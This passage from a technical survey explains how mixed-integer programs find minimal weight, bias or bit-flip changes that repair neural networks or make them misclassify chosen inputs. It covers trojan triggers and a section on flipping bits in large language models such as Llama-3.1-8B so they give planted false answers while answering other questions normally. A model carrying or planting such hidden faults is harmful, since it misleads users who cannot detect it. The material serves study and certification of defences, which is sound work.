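If neither parameter may change by more than 2, the attack is impossible, because the bias has to rise by 2.667. The solver proves this in one branching step. Within the limit, the value entering the neuron at $x = 0.5$ can range from −3.5 to 2.5, and the relaxed program has a solution in which the neuron is 64% on. The solver therefore tries the neuron fully off and fully on, and finds no solution in either case.

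That proof applies only to the hidden layer. An attacker who changes the output layer can stay within the limit by raising B's bias by 1.6 and lowering its weight from 1 to −0.2, which gives the same two logits, 1.6 and 1.4. The total change is 2.8, compared with 3.8 for the hidden layer.

### Exact repair of one layer

Majd and colleagues use nearly the same program to repair networks. They hold the inputs to the changed layer constant, give each later ReLU a 0-1 variable for every sample, and require the outputs to satisfy linear constraints. But they minimise a different objective, the network's squared error on a set of samples plus the largest change to any parameter. The squared error makes this a mixed-integer quadratic program. Minimising squared error protects other predictions only on average, so an attacker who wants to preserve specific labels would need to add them as constraints.

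Their smallest test used a network with two hidden layers of three ReLUs each, trained to rotate points in a plane by 45 degrees. The repair had to keep every output inside a given square. With 200 samples, changing the first layer requires 1,200 binary variables and changing the second requires 600. A larger network, with three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each, was trained to compute the position of a robot arm's tip from its joint angles. The repair had to keep the tip out of a space reserved for a human worker. The researchers used 500 samples and changed either the last hidden layer, which requires 10,000 binary variables, or the output layer, which requires none.

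| Network | Layer changed | 0-1 variables | Largest parameter change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | First hidden | 1,200 | 0.391 |
| | Second hidden | 600 | 0.441 |
| | Output | 0 | 0.761 |
| Robot arm | Third hidden | 10,000 | 0.576 |
| | Output | 0 | 0.802 |

Changing the hidden layers required smaller changes than changing the output layer and left the networks more accurate. The objective also includes the error, so these are not the smallest possible changes. In the one-neuron example, the output layer needed the smaller change, so neither choice is always better.

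The solver, Gurobi, found solutions faster for later hidden layers, which need fewer 0-1 variables. The paper gives no solving times, but it describes the program as hard to solve for high-dimensional systems with large input spaces. Majd and colleagues changed only the last layer in their other two tests, which used an aircraft collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers and a robot controller.

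### Why changing two layers is harder

Changing the weights of two layers creates products of unknowns, even if the layers aren't adjacent, because changing one layer alters the input to every later layer. Changing three layers creates products of three unknowns.

No set of linear inequalities can describe such a product exactly. In the one-neuron example, let $u$ be B's new output weight and $h$ the neuron's new output at $x = 2$, with B's output bias kept at zero. Preserving that sample requires $uh \le 1.4$. The pairs $u = 0.5, h = 2.8$ and $u = 2.8, h = 0.5$ both satisfy this, but the pair halfway between them, $u = h = 1.65$, gives 2.72. Linear constraints that allow two points always allow their midpoint. Some solvers can handle products by dividing the ranges of the real-valued variables into ever smaller pieces, but this adds a second search to the one over ReLU states.

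### Changing only the biases

Biases are an exception. Each layer adds its biases after multiplying by its weights, so an attacker who keeps the weights constant can change the biases of every layer without creating products of variables. Papusha and colleagues chose to change biases for this reason in their experiment, which made a network classify an image of a 1 as a 7.

Their network had two layers, with 33 and 10 units, each followed by a ReLU, so the solver had 43 biases to change. The constraints need a separate copy of the network for each of the eleven images, so the solver also had to determine 473 ReLU states. That is under a tenth of the 5,000 in the example above, yet the solver took four hours.

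Papusha and colleagues attribute much of the running time to their solver's exact arithmetic, which stored every number as a fraction of arbitrary precision. When they rounded the network's parameters to 10 bits and switched to floating-point arithmetic, the running time fell to 30 minutes. Averaged over three such runs, the altered network's accuracy was 89.2% overall but only 68.9% on 1s. A mixed-integer solver also uses floating-point arithmetic, so it avoids the slowdown from exact fractions but can make small rounding errors.

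These runs only tested whether a change of at most 0.25 per bias existed. To find the smallest change, the attacker would need a binary search over that limit. A MILP needs only one run because its objective includes the size of the change.

Biases are also less flexible than weights. In the one-neuron example, the attack cannot succeed by changing only the biases, whether in one layer or both. It requires B's logit to be lower at $x = 2$ than at $x = 0.5$, but the value entering the neuron is always 1.5 higher at $x = 2$, so B's logit can never be lower there.

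### Choosing the values between layers

Products also disappear if the attacker decides in advance what the layer between two changed layers should output for each sample. The part of the network before that point must then produce these known values, and the part after it receives them as input. Each part becomes a separate problem with one changed layer, but choosing the intermediate values is difficult.

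3M-DNN, the repair tool by Refaeli and Katz, searches for new output values for hidden units. In the small example where changing a second layer reduced the total change from 2.21 to 2.11, two units in the middle of the network output 0.01 and 100. The tool tries 0 and 100 instead. To produce these values, one weight in the first part of the network must change by 0.01. Getting the desired label from them takes a change of 2.1 in the second part.

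The tool limits the search to a grid of possible shifts in the intermediate values. Its greedy version starts from no shift, tries moving each unit up or down by one step, and keeps the move with the smallest total change. A layer of 20 units has 40 such moves, and each requires solving two one-layer problems. When time runs out, the tool returns the best change it has found, which may not be the smallest possible.

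Refaeli and Katz compared the greedy search over two layers with changing the output layer alone, using an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. They corrected one or two images at a time, with 2,000 problems of each kind and a limit of 1,000 seconds, and measured weight changes by their ℓ∞ size.

| Images corrected | Average change, two layers | Average change, output layer | Accuracy, two layers | Accuracy, output layer |
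|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0305 | 0.0307 | 94.0% | 93.9% |
| 2 | 0.0459 | 0.0464 | 91.8% | 91.6% |

Adding a second layer reduced the average change by only about 1%. The one-layer method usually finished within a minute. In a separate test on 100 single images, the tool could change any layer in each half of the network, and the average change fell to 0.0133. The comparison is rough because the images were different, but it suggests the choice of layer matters more than the number of layers.

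Refaeli and Katz also ran one three-layer search for an hour. It returned a change of 0.251, larger than any of the 2,000 output-layer changes for single images. Since a three-layer change can leave two of the layers unchanged, the best three-layer change can't be larger than the best output-layer change for the same image. The search probably missed much better solutions.

An attack with many preserved samples would be harder for 3M-DNN. The method shifts the intermediate values by the same amount for every sample, whereas an attacker would want to shift those of the chosen samples and leave the others nearly unchanged. The first part of the network must also produce the intermediate values exactly, which adds 20 equations per sample if there are 20 units.

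Goebbels (2021), in *Training of ReLU Activated Multilayer Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, used a similar separation to train networks from random weights. The algorithm works backwards from the output layer and solves two programs for each layer:

1. Keep the layer's inputs constant and choose the weights that bring its outputs as close as possible to their targets.
2. Keep the new weights constant and adjust the inputs, each by about 10% at most, to bring the outputs closer still. The adjusted inputs become the targets for the layer before.

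Every neuron has its own targets, so the first program splits into a separate MILP for each neuron, with one 0-1 variable per image. The exact attack program doesn't split, because the label constraints depend on all the neurons.

Goebbels trained an MNIST network with three hidden layers of eight ReLUs, using batches of 100 images. From a good random start, the method labelled all 100 images in a batch correctly, but accuracy on the rest of the training set was low. Training on 20 batches in turn took 1,448 seconds and reached at best 69% test accuracy, compared with 73.3% for ordinary gradient training of the same network. To keep accuracy on earlier batches from falling, Goebbels limited each weight's change per batch to 60% of its value plus 0.01, which also shortened the solving time.

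The output layer was much easier to adjust. A linear program changed its weights using all 60,000 training images at once. Applying this step after ten batches raised test accuracy to as much as 75.8%, and the whole procedure took about a thousand seconds of processor time.

### Decoupled networks

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) removes the 0-1 variables by changing the form of the network. A weight in a ReLU network affects both which ReLUs are on and what those ReLUs output. The paper's "decoupled" network separates these roles by keeping two copies of the weights. The first copy determines which ReLUs are on, as in an ordinary network. The second computes the output using the on-off states from the first.

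When its two copies are identical, the decoupled network gives the same outputs as the original. The repair changes one layer of the second copy. This cannot switch any ReLU on or off, so each sample's output is linear in the change. A linear program can therefore find the smallest repair of that layer or prove that none exists. The method also works for smooth activations, which the second copy replaces with their tangent lines.

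The paper's example shows why this doesn't solve the original problem. For inputs above zero, its small network computes

$$-\max(0, x) + \max(0, x - 1),$$

which gives −0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and −1 at $x = 1.5$. The repair must bring the first output to between −1 and −0.8 and the second to between −0.2 and 0. The linear program does this by raising the first unit's input weight by 0.6 and the second's by 1.133, so that the decoupled network outputs −0.8 and −0.2. If the same weights go into an ordinary network, the second unit becomes $\max(0, 2.133x - 1)$, which is already on at $x = 0.5$. The output there is about −0.73, and the repair fails.

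The one-neuron example shows the opposite error. The linear program has no solution, although an ordinary network has one, because a decoupled network keeps the neuron off at $x = 0.5$ whatever the new weight and bias. The two kinds of network give the same outputs only when the change is confined to the output layer, because no ReLU comes after it.

Decoupling is therefore of little use to an attacker who overwrites parameters in memory, which holds only one copy of the weights. Someone who publishes a model file could include both copies, but the file would hold twice as many weights and need different code to run.

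An attacker can still use the idea on an ordinary network by requiring every ReLU to keep its current state on every sample. This fixes all the 0-1 variables in advance and leaves a linear program. Any solution is a valid attack, though perhaps not the smallest. If there is no solution, an attack that switches some ReLUs may still exist, as in the one-neuron example.

Sotoudeh and Thakur could repair much larger networks because they avoided 0-1 variables. They repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 parameters, reduced to nine classes. The repair set contained up to 752 photographs that such classifiers often get wrong, and SqueezeNet labelled 18.6% of them correctly. The table gives results for the layer whose repair reduced accuracy least on about 500 ordinary photographs.

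| Photographs | Time | Accuracy lost on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 min 39 s | 3.6 points |
| 200 | 2 min 51 s | 1.1 points |
| 400 | 4 min 45 s | 5.1 points |
| 752 | 8 min 28 s | 5.3 points |

With up to 400 photographs, the method could find a repair in any of the ten layers tested. With all 752, it found a repair in seven layers, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on one. Gradient training on the same photographs also corrected them all, but lost 8.2 to 15.4 points. Changing earlier layers tended to damage other predictions more than changing later ones.

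Other methods alter the network's structure further. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) uses linear programs to find small "patch" networks, which it adds around the faulty inputs. *PRUNE* (2025) uses patches for unlearning, or making a network forget particular training data.

### How the five methods compare

| Source | Aim | Parameters changed | Network | Samples | Time | Result |
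|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goebbels | Training | All layers, one at a time | Three hidden layers of 8 | 20 batches of 100 | 24 min | 69% test accuracy |
| Majd and colleagues | Repair | One layer | Three hidden layers of 20 | 500 | Not reported | Constraints met |
| Papusha and colleagues | Attack | Biases of both layers | Layers of 33 and 10 | 11 | 4 h | All 11 labels as required |
| Refaeli and Katz | Repair | Two layers | Six hidden layers of 20 | 1 or 2 | Up to 17 min | Change about 1% smaller than for the output layer alone |
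| Sotoudeh and Thakur | Repair | One layer of a decoupled network | SqueezeNet, 18 layers | 752 | 8 min for the best layer | 7 of 10 layers repaired |

Only Majd and colleagues solved an exact mixed-integer program for a hidden layer of an ordinary trained network, and their largest program involved a single layer of 20 ReLUs. Sotoudeh and Thakur's result is much larger, but it is for a different kind of network.

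### What changes when repair becomes attack

Replacing the correct labels with wrong ones turns any of these repair programs into an attack, but the new labels may be harder to satisfy.

In a repair, the corrected input usually belongs to the same class as the correctly labelled inputs around it, so it helps if the change spreads to similar inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an MNIST network on 100 lines, each running from a clear digit to a foggy version of it. Changing the last layer raised accuracy on a separate set of foggy digits from 19.5% to 65.5%. An attacker wants the network to classify one image differently from its neighbours, so the same spreading causes unwanted errors. In Papusha and colleagues' experiment, forcing the network to classify one 1 as a 7 made it misclassify many other 1s. As in an output-layer attack, requiring the neighbours to keep their correct labels can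 make the necessary weight change larger or the attack impossible.

The attacker may also have a larger margin to overcome than someone correcting a borderline error, because a trained network usually labels its training images correctly and with a large margin. But some repairs start from equally confident mistakes. SqueezeNet labelled a photograph of a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence, and the method still corrected photographs of this kind.

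### Repair methods from 2026

Two recent repair methods avoid the exact hidden-layer program. In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repair text-classifying Transformers by changing the layer just before the output layer. They argue that the output layer has too few weights because many language tasks have only two to five classes. As in the attack, the repair must give one set of samples new labels and preserve the current labels of another.

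WARP replaces the activation with its tangent line at the current weights, which makes the margins linear in the weight change. It then solves a quadratic program, updates the weights, computes new tangent lines and repeats until the true margins are large enough. Hsu and colleagues report that on two Transformers, every repaired sample got the correct label and every preserved one kept its label. The final check uses the real network, so a successful result doesn't depend on the approximation, but a failed run doesn't prove that no suitable change exists.

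Using tangent lines brings back the zero-gradient problem. At $x = 0.5$ in the one-neuron example, the tangent is flat, so in the linear model no change to the neuron affects B's logit. Before starting, WARP measures this kind of insensitivity. If it is severe, WARP first trains the layer briefly by gradient descent on separate data, until weight changes have more effect on the margins.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a method for repairing classifiers that treat people differently because of attributes such as age or gender. ProF first adjusts the hidden layers by gradient descent, without a guarantee, and then uses a MILP to change only the final layer. The MILP step guarantees that everyone in a given set of similar people gets the same decision, even if the set contains infinitely many possible inputs. An attacker could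 do the same, using gradients to move the feature vectors into a favourable position and then a solver to make the output layer meet the label constraints exactly.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that repair tools generally search over real-valued weights and then round the result. Rounding can undo an exact solution. In the one-neuron example, the new weight of −0.133 and bias of 1.667 become −0.1 and 1.7 when rounded to one decimal place. B's logit at $x = 2$ is then 1.5, which ties with A's. A weight of −0.2 and a bias of 1.7 would have met both constraints, but the solver is guaranteed to find such a pair only if the program restricts the parameters to one decimal place from the start.

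## Changing weights stored as bits

Many deployed networks are quantised, meaning that each weight is a whole number, often of 4 or 8 bits, multiplied by a fixed step size. This saves memory and speeds up calculation. Each bit is 0 or 1, so an attack on the bits is an integer program, and the size of the change is the number of bits that flip. Rounding cannot invalidate the solution, because the program chooses the stored bits directly.

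### One 8-bit weight

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, attack networks that store weights in two's complement, the usual format for signed whole numbers. A weight with the bits $a_8 a_7 \dots a_1$ has the value

$$w = \sigma\,(-128a_8 + 64a_7 + 32a_6 + \dots + 2a_2 + a_1),$$

where $\sigma$ is the step size of its layer. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the bits 00010100 represent $0.01 \times (16 + 4) = 0.20$. The table shows what one flip does to this weight.

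| Bit flipped | Stored bits | Whole number | Weight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 00010100 | 20 | 0.20 | – |
| Top | 10010100 | −108 | −1.08 | −1.28 |
| Second from top | 01010100 | 84 | 0.84 | +0.64 |
| Bottom | 00010101 | 21 | 0.21 | +0.01 |

Flipping the top bit changes the weight 128 times as much as flipping the bottom bit. The direction of the change depends on the bit's current value. Flipping the top bit lowers any weight that is zero or positive and raises any negative one, so a single flip can raise this weight by at most 0.64. No combination of flips can move the weight outside the range from −1.28 to 1.27, so the format acts as a box constraint.

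### The program for the output layer

Let $u_q = 1$ if bit $q$ flips and 0 if it does not. The new weight is

$$\hat{w} = w + \sigma \sum_{q=1}^{8} c_q\,(1 - 2a_q)\,u_q, \qquad c_8 = -128, \quad c_q = 2^{q-1} \text{ for } q < 8.$$

The factor $1 - 2a_q$ is 1 for a stored 0 and −1 for a stored 1. The attacker knows every $a_q$, so the new weight is linear in the flips $u_q$. If only the output layer changes, the logits are linear in the weights, and the label constraints for real-valued weights apply unchanged. The attacker minimises the sum of all the $u_q$.

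This program needs no big-M constant, because flipping a bit changes the weight by a known amount. But it has far more 0-1 variables. A layer with 150 features, ten classes and 8-bit weights needs 12,000, while a targeted attack on real-valued output weights needed none.

The two-class example from the output layer can show how the solver picks bits. This time the biases stay at zero, and the attacker only needs to move the sample $(2, 1)$ from A to B and keep $(3, 2)$ in A, again with $\gamma = 0.1$. With $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the changes to B's two weights minus the changes to A's, the constraints are

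$$2q_1 + q_2 \ge 1.1, \qquad 3q_1 + 2q_2 \le 0.9.$$

Doubling the first inequality and subtracting the second gives $q_1 \ge 1.3$, and the second then requires $q_2 \le -1.5$. With a step size of 0.01, one flip changes a weight by at most 1.28, so the attacker needs at least two flips for $q_1$ and two for $q_2$. Four flips are enough:

| Weight | Before | Value of the flipped bit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
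| A's first | 1.00 | −1.28 | −0.28 |
| A's second | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| B's first | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| B's second | 1.00 | −1.28 | −0.28 |

The logits of A and B become −0.24 and −0.12 for the chosen sample, and −0.20 and −0.32 for the preserved one, so both constraints hold.

The real-valued change with the smallest ℓ1 norm is $q_1 = 1.3$ and $q_2 = -1.5$. Its norm is 2.8, compared with 2.96 for the four flips, but storing it would take six flips. An attacker who wants few flips therefore has to include the bits as variables in the mixed-integer program from the start.

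### The two losses and the flip limit

Like the fault sneaking attack, the attack by Bai and colleagues uses penalties instead of label constraints. It targets one chosen sample at a time, with correct label $s$ and target label $t$, and changes only the output weights of those two classes. For a network with 64 features and 8-bit weights, this leaves $2 \times 64 \times 8 = 1{,}024$ bits that the attack can change.

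The first loss pushes the chosen sample into the target class:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \max(\tau + \gamma - \hat{z}_t,\; 0) + \max(\hat{z}_s - \tau + \gamma,\; 0).$$

Here $\hat{z}_s$ and $\hat{z}_t$ are the logits after the flips, and $\tau$ is the highest original logit among all classes except $s$. The first term is zero once the target's logit is at least $\tau + \gamma$, and the second is zero once the correct class's logit is at most $\tau - \gamma$. The other classes' weights don't change, so their logits for this sample cannot exceed $\tau$, and the target has the highest logit when both terms are zero.

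Reducing this loss to zero requires more than misclassifying the sample. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 12, the target 5 and the best remaining class 7. Raising the target's logit above 12 would cause the misclassification. But with $\gamma = 10$, the value used on CIFAR-10, the loss reaches zero only when the target's logit is at least 17 and the correct class's is at most −3. An attack can succeed before the loss reaches zero, but flips that aren't needed for the misclassification can still lower the loss.

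The second loss protects other predictions. It adds up the cross-entropy on $N$ other samples, with $\hat{p}_{y_i}(x_i)$ for the probability that the altered network gives to the correct label of sample $i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat{p}_{y_i}(x_i).$$

The whole program is

$$\min_{\hat{a}} \; \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda \mathcal{L}_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{a} \in \{0,1\}^n, \quad \text{number of flips} \le k,$$

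where $\hat{a}$ contains the new values of the $n$ bits. A larger $\lambda$ gives more protection to the other samples but makes the attack more likely to fail. The only hard limits are the 0-1 condition and the number of flips.

The program also doesn't minimise the number of flips. Bai and colleagues start with a small $k$ and a large $\lambda$, and halve $\lambda$ after each failure. If the attack still fails after eight values of $\lambda$, they double $k$ and start again. Since they stop at the first success, they never check whether a smaller limit would have worked.

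### When the program becomes mixed-integer

An attack that chooses only bits is a binary integer program. It becomes mixed-integer when the attacker also chooses a continuous variable. In their 2022 extension, Bai and colleagues add such a variable, $q$, which alters the attacked images, so the first loss depends on both $q$ and the bits.

Their example is a trigger, a square patch that the attacker can paste onto any image. The algorithm chooses the patch's continuous pixel values together with the bit flips. The altered network should assign every image with the patch to the target class and classify images without it as before. On CIFAR-10, with a 10 × 10 patch and an 8-bit ResNet-20, an average of 4.5 flips gave a success rate of 96.1%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 92.2% to 88.1%.

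The patch and the flips can partly replace each other. In a separate test of patch sizes on the same network, a 6 × 6 patch needed 14.9 flips on average, while a 16 × 16 patch needed only 0.1. The larger patch covers a quarter of the image and succeeded 99.99% of the time, so that attack relied almost entirely on changing the input.

*Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2022) replaces the patch with faint noise and small shifts in pixel positions, which are also continuous variables. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, flipping ten bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18 gave a success rate of 95.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 69.5% to 68.6%. Altering the images without flipping any bits succeeded 70.5% of the time. Choosing the image changes first and the flips afterwards succeeded 89.2% of the time, so part of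 the gain came from solving for both together.

An attacker who wants a particular training image to be misclassified without altering it does not need a trigger. The version that changes only bits is therefore closer to the attack on chosen samples, although the 2022 papers are the ones that use the term "mixed integer programming".

### Replacing 0-1 variables with a box and a sphere

To solve either version, Bai and colleagues use ℓp-Box ADMM, a method that Wu and Ghanem published in 2018. It replaces the 0-1 condition with two continuous ones:

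$$\hat{a} \in \{0,1\}^n \iff \hat{a} \in [0,1]^n \;\text{ and }\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\hat{a}_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{n}{4}.$$

The first condition defines a box, and the second defines a sphere around the box's centre. Every entry of a point in the box is within $\tfrac{1}{2}$ of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so each term in the sum is at most $\tfrac{1}{4}$. The sum can reach $n/4$ only if every term equals $\tfrac{1}{4}$, so every entry must be 0 or 1. With two bits, the box is a square and the sphere is a circle that meets it only at its four corners.

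The flip limit also has a smooth form. The term $(\hat{a}_i - a_i)^2$ is 1 if bit $i$ flips and 0 otherwise, so the number of flips equals the squared distance between the old and new bits.

ADMM then keeps a working version of the bits, which can take fractional values, and two copies. One copy must lie in the box and the other on the sphere. Each round has three steps:

1. Add a correction for past disagreement to the working values, then take the nearest point in the box as one copy and the nearest point on the sphere as the other.
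2. Move the working values by gradient descent to lower the two losses, bring them closer to both copies and respect the flip limit.
3. Update the corrections according to the disagreement that remains, and increase the penalty for disagreement by 1%.

For example, if the working values for two bits are $(0.9, 0.4)$ and the corrections are zero, the box copy is also $(0.9, 0.4)$. The sphere copy is about $(1.19, 0.33)$, found by moving straight outwards from the centre $(0.5, 0.5)$ to the circle. The copies can match only at a corner of the box, so the growing penalty pushes the working values towards 0 or 1. The algorithm stops when the working values nearly match both copies, or after 2,000 rounds.

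### Why the exact reformulation proves no optimum

Together, the box and the sphere allow exactly the same solutions as the 0-1 condition. The reformulation doesn't make the problem easier, because the permitted points are still isolated corners. Every corner is trivially a local optimum, since no other permitted point lies nearby. An algorithm that reaches one may therefore still have missed a distant corner that has a lower loss or needs fewer flips.

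Proving that a solution is optimal requires a lower bound that holds for every corner of the box. For the attack that changes only bits, dropping the sphere constraint and keeping the box would provide one. The logits are linear in the bits and both losses are convex, so a solver could find the relaxed program's true minimum, and branch and bound could then tighten the bound. ADMM does not compute such a bound. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot guarantee convergence, because gradient descent solves the second step only approximately, though the algorithm converged well in their experiments.

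ADMM can therefore prove that an attack exists by finding one, but if it finds none, a working set of flips may still exist. Verification against bit flips requires proving that no permitted set of flips changes the label.

### Results on image classifiers

Bai and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from ImageNet, each in a separate attack on the original network. They used 100 images for each of the ten target classes on CIFAR-10 and 20 images for each of 50 target classes on ImageNet. The second loss covered 128 other images on CIFAR-10 and 512 on ImageNet. Every attack succeeded. The table gives averages over the 1,000 attacks on each dataset, including figures that Bai and colleagues repeat in the 2022 extension.

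| Dataset | Network | Bits per weight | Mean flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 8 | 5.57 | 92.16% | 88.20% |
| | ResNet-20 | 4 | 5.25 | 91.90% | 87.82% |
| | VGG-16 | 8 | 7.40 | 93.20% | 86.06% |
| | VGG-16 | 4 | 6.26 | 92.61% | 85.91% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 8 | 7.37 | 69.50% | 69.41% |
| | ResNet-18 | 4 | 7.96 | 66.77% | 66.69% |
| | VGG-16 | 8 | 69.89 | 73.31% | 73.28% |
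| | VGG-16 | 4 | 69.72 | 71.76% | 71.73% |

On CIFAR-10, making the network misclassify a single image lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points, or roughly 400 to 700 additional errors per 10,000 images. The losses on ImageNet were much smaller, but the attack changes the weights of only two of the 1,000 classes. A loss of 0.09 points on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images is 45 errors, and the correct and target classes together have only 100 images in that set. If most of the errors fell in those two classes, anyone who checked accuracy class by class would easily notice them.

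The next table compares the attack with other methods on the 8-bit ResNets. T-BFA and TBT are earlier attacks that choose bits by heuristic search.

| Method | Mean flips, CIFAR-10 | Success | Mean flips, ImageNet | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the output layer | 1,508 | 100% | 277,424 | 100% |
| TBT | 247 | 97.3% | 577 | 99.9% |
| Fault sneaking attack | 186 | 98.9% | 441 | 99.7% |
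| Gradient descent attack | 27 | 99.8% | 19 | 100% |
| T-BFA | 10 | 98.7% | 25 | 79.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | 6 | 100% | 7 | 100% |

Most of these methods were designed for different problems. T-BFA is meant to make a network misclassify a whole class, and TBT any image with a trigger, while the fault sneaking and gradient descent attacks were designed for real-valued weights. Bai and colleagues' method took 113 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, while the gradient descent attack took 0.7 and 62.

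None of the baselines finds a proven minimum, so the comparison doesn't show how close six or seven flips is to the minimum. The starting limit, which also affects the counts, was 5 for the ResNets and for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, but 50 for VGG-16 on ImageNet. Bai and colleagues attribute the much higher count for VGG-16 on ImageNet partly to its greater width, but the higher starting limit may also have contributed.

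Another experiment supports this. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 with a penalty that removes weights close to zero, a defence against bit flips, and raised the starting limit from 5 to 50. The mean rose from 7.4 to 51.1 flips, with a standard deviation of only 4.3. The algorithm apparently used almost every flip it was allowed, so the mean is a poor measure of how many flips the defence made necessary.

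### Validation images, not training images

All the attacked images came from the validation sets. Bai and colleagues assume that the attacker has a few ordinary samples but cannot access the training process or change the training data. The program uses only a sample's feature vector and label, so an attacker with a training image could run it unchanged.

Training images usually have larger margins than new ones, however, so a chosen training image may need more flips or larger ones. The 8-bit ResNet-18 mislabelled about 30% of ImageNet's validation images before any attack. Since the researchers drew their images at random, many of the 1,000 attacks probably started from an image that the network already got wrong. The 100% success rate is therefore good evidence that the method works on individual images, but it doesn't measure how well the method works on training images.

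### Targeted flips in language models

In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) pursue the same goal in large language models. They flip bits so that a model gives a false answer to a chosen question but still answers other questions normally. They describe this as the first attack of its kind on language models.

A language model's output layer resembles a classifier's, with one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If only this layer changes, forcing a false answer means giving each token of that answer the highest logit at its step, which the output-layer program could express. But the layer is very large, with more than 500 million weights in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models attacked.

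Guo and colleagues search by gradients instead of solving an integer program. They choose one bit at a time:

1. Compute the gradient of a loss that falls as the false answer's keywords become more likely.
2. Multiply the size of each weight's gradient by the largest change that one flip could make to that weight, ignoring flips that would take it outside its layer's original range. Keep the 100 flips with the highest scores.
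3. Try each of these flips, measure its effect on the false answer and on unrelated data, and keep the one with the best balance.

The search repeats these steps until the model gives the false answers or the number of flips reaches 50.

The range limit matters because some of the models stored their weights in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a BF16 weight can make it infinite, and without the limit the first flip caused a runtime error in all three models tested. The effects of flipping several bits in a floating-point weight aren't additive, so the linear formula for two's complement fails in that case. An exact program could give each weight one 0-1 variable for every new value it might take, and allow at most one of them to be 1.

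The researchers targeted two questions at once, who the first president of the United States was and which mountain is the highest in the world. The false answers were another early president and Mount Chimborazo. The table gives the number of bit flips when the search covered only the output layer.

| Model | 8-bit integers | BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 7 |
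| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 | 14 |

These false answers were relatively easy to produce because the researchers chose names whose first token already had one of the 20 highest logits. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B in BF16, the attack needed 4 bit flips for the plausible answers and 32 for the unrelated names "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon". The unrelated names also did more damage. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, the model scored 0.76 after the attack with plausible answers and 0.52 after the attack with unrelated names. Guo and colleagues don't report the unaltered models' scores, so it is unclear how much damage the attack with plausible answers did.

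The greedy search can also miss much smaller attacks. On the DeepSeek model in BF16, it found an attack using 7 bit flips when it searched only the output layer, but one using 36 when it searched the last quarter of the model. The last quarter includes the output layer, so the 7-flip attack was available there too.

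## How large a problem a solver can handle and what its answer proves

A branch-and-bound solver tracks the size of the smallest working attack it has found and a lower bound that no permitted attack can go below. The search ends when the two numbers meet, as they did at two changed weights in the opening example, but on larger problems time often runs out first.

Suppose the attacker wants to change as few parameters as possible. After an hour, the solver has found an attack that changes 12 parameters and proved a lower bound of 9, so the gap is $(12 - 9)/12 = 25\%$. The attack works, and no permitted attack changes fewer than 9 parameters, but one that changes 9, 10 or 11 may exist.

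| Solver's result | What the attacker learns | What the defender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with 12 changes, bound 12 | The smallest attack | Every permitted attack needs at least 12 changes |
| Attack with 12 changes, bound 9 | A working attack, perhaps not the smallest | Every permitted attack needs at least 9 changes |
| Proof that there is no solution | The samples, layers or limits have to change | No permitted attack exists |
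| Timeout, no attack, bound 9 | Nothing usable | Any attack that exists needs at least 9 changes |

A run that stops early can therefore still be useful. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* makes the same point about poisoning, where any valid solution the solver finds is an attack and the bounds it proves are guarantees.

### What a proof covers

A proof that no attack exists applies only to the samples, layers and limits in the program and to stricter versions of it, such as those with smaller limits, more preserved samples or fewer layers to change. An attack may still exist under looser constraints. In the one-neuron example, no attack on the hidden layer works with a limit of 2 per parameter, but an attack does work with a limit of 2.667 or on the output layer.

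A defender who wants to protect one training image should leave the preserved samples out of the mixed-integer program. A proof that no permitted weight change relabels the image also rules out attacks that keep other images' labels intact. A proof that includes a thousand preserved images rules out only attacks that keep all thousand labels, so an attacker who accepts a few extra errors might still succeed.

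### What makes a program slow

The number of 0-1 variables determines how many branches are possible, but the quality of the relaxation determines how many the solver has to explore. The smallest hidden-layer attack in the one-neuron example has an ℓ1 size of 3.8. If each parameter may change by up to 3, the value $v$ entering the neuron at $x = 0.5$ lies between −5 and 4. The relaxed big-M constraints then allow any output up to

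$$\frac{4(v + 5)}{9}.$$

At the original value, $v = -0.5$, this limit is 2, although the neuron outputs zero. The attack needs an output of only 1.6, so the unchanged network counts as a successful attack in the relaxation, and the lower bound is zero. Branching once on this neuron raises the bound to 3.8. In a program with thousands of ReLU states, the solver may have to branch on many of them before the bound rises much.

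Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* that, for ReLU networks in general, big-M programs have weak relaxations, while the main alternative, a disjunctive formulation, becomes prohibitively large.

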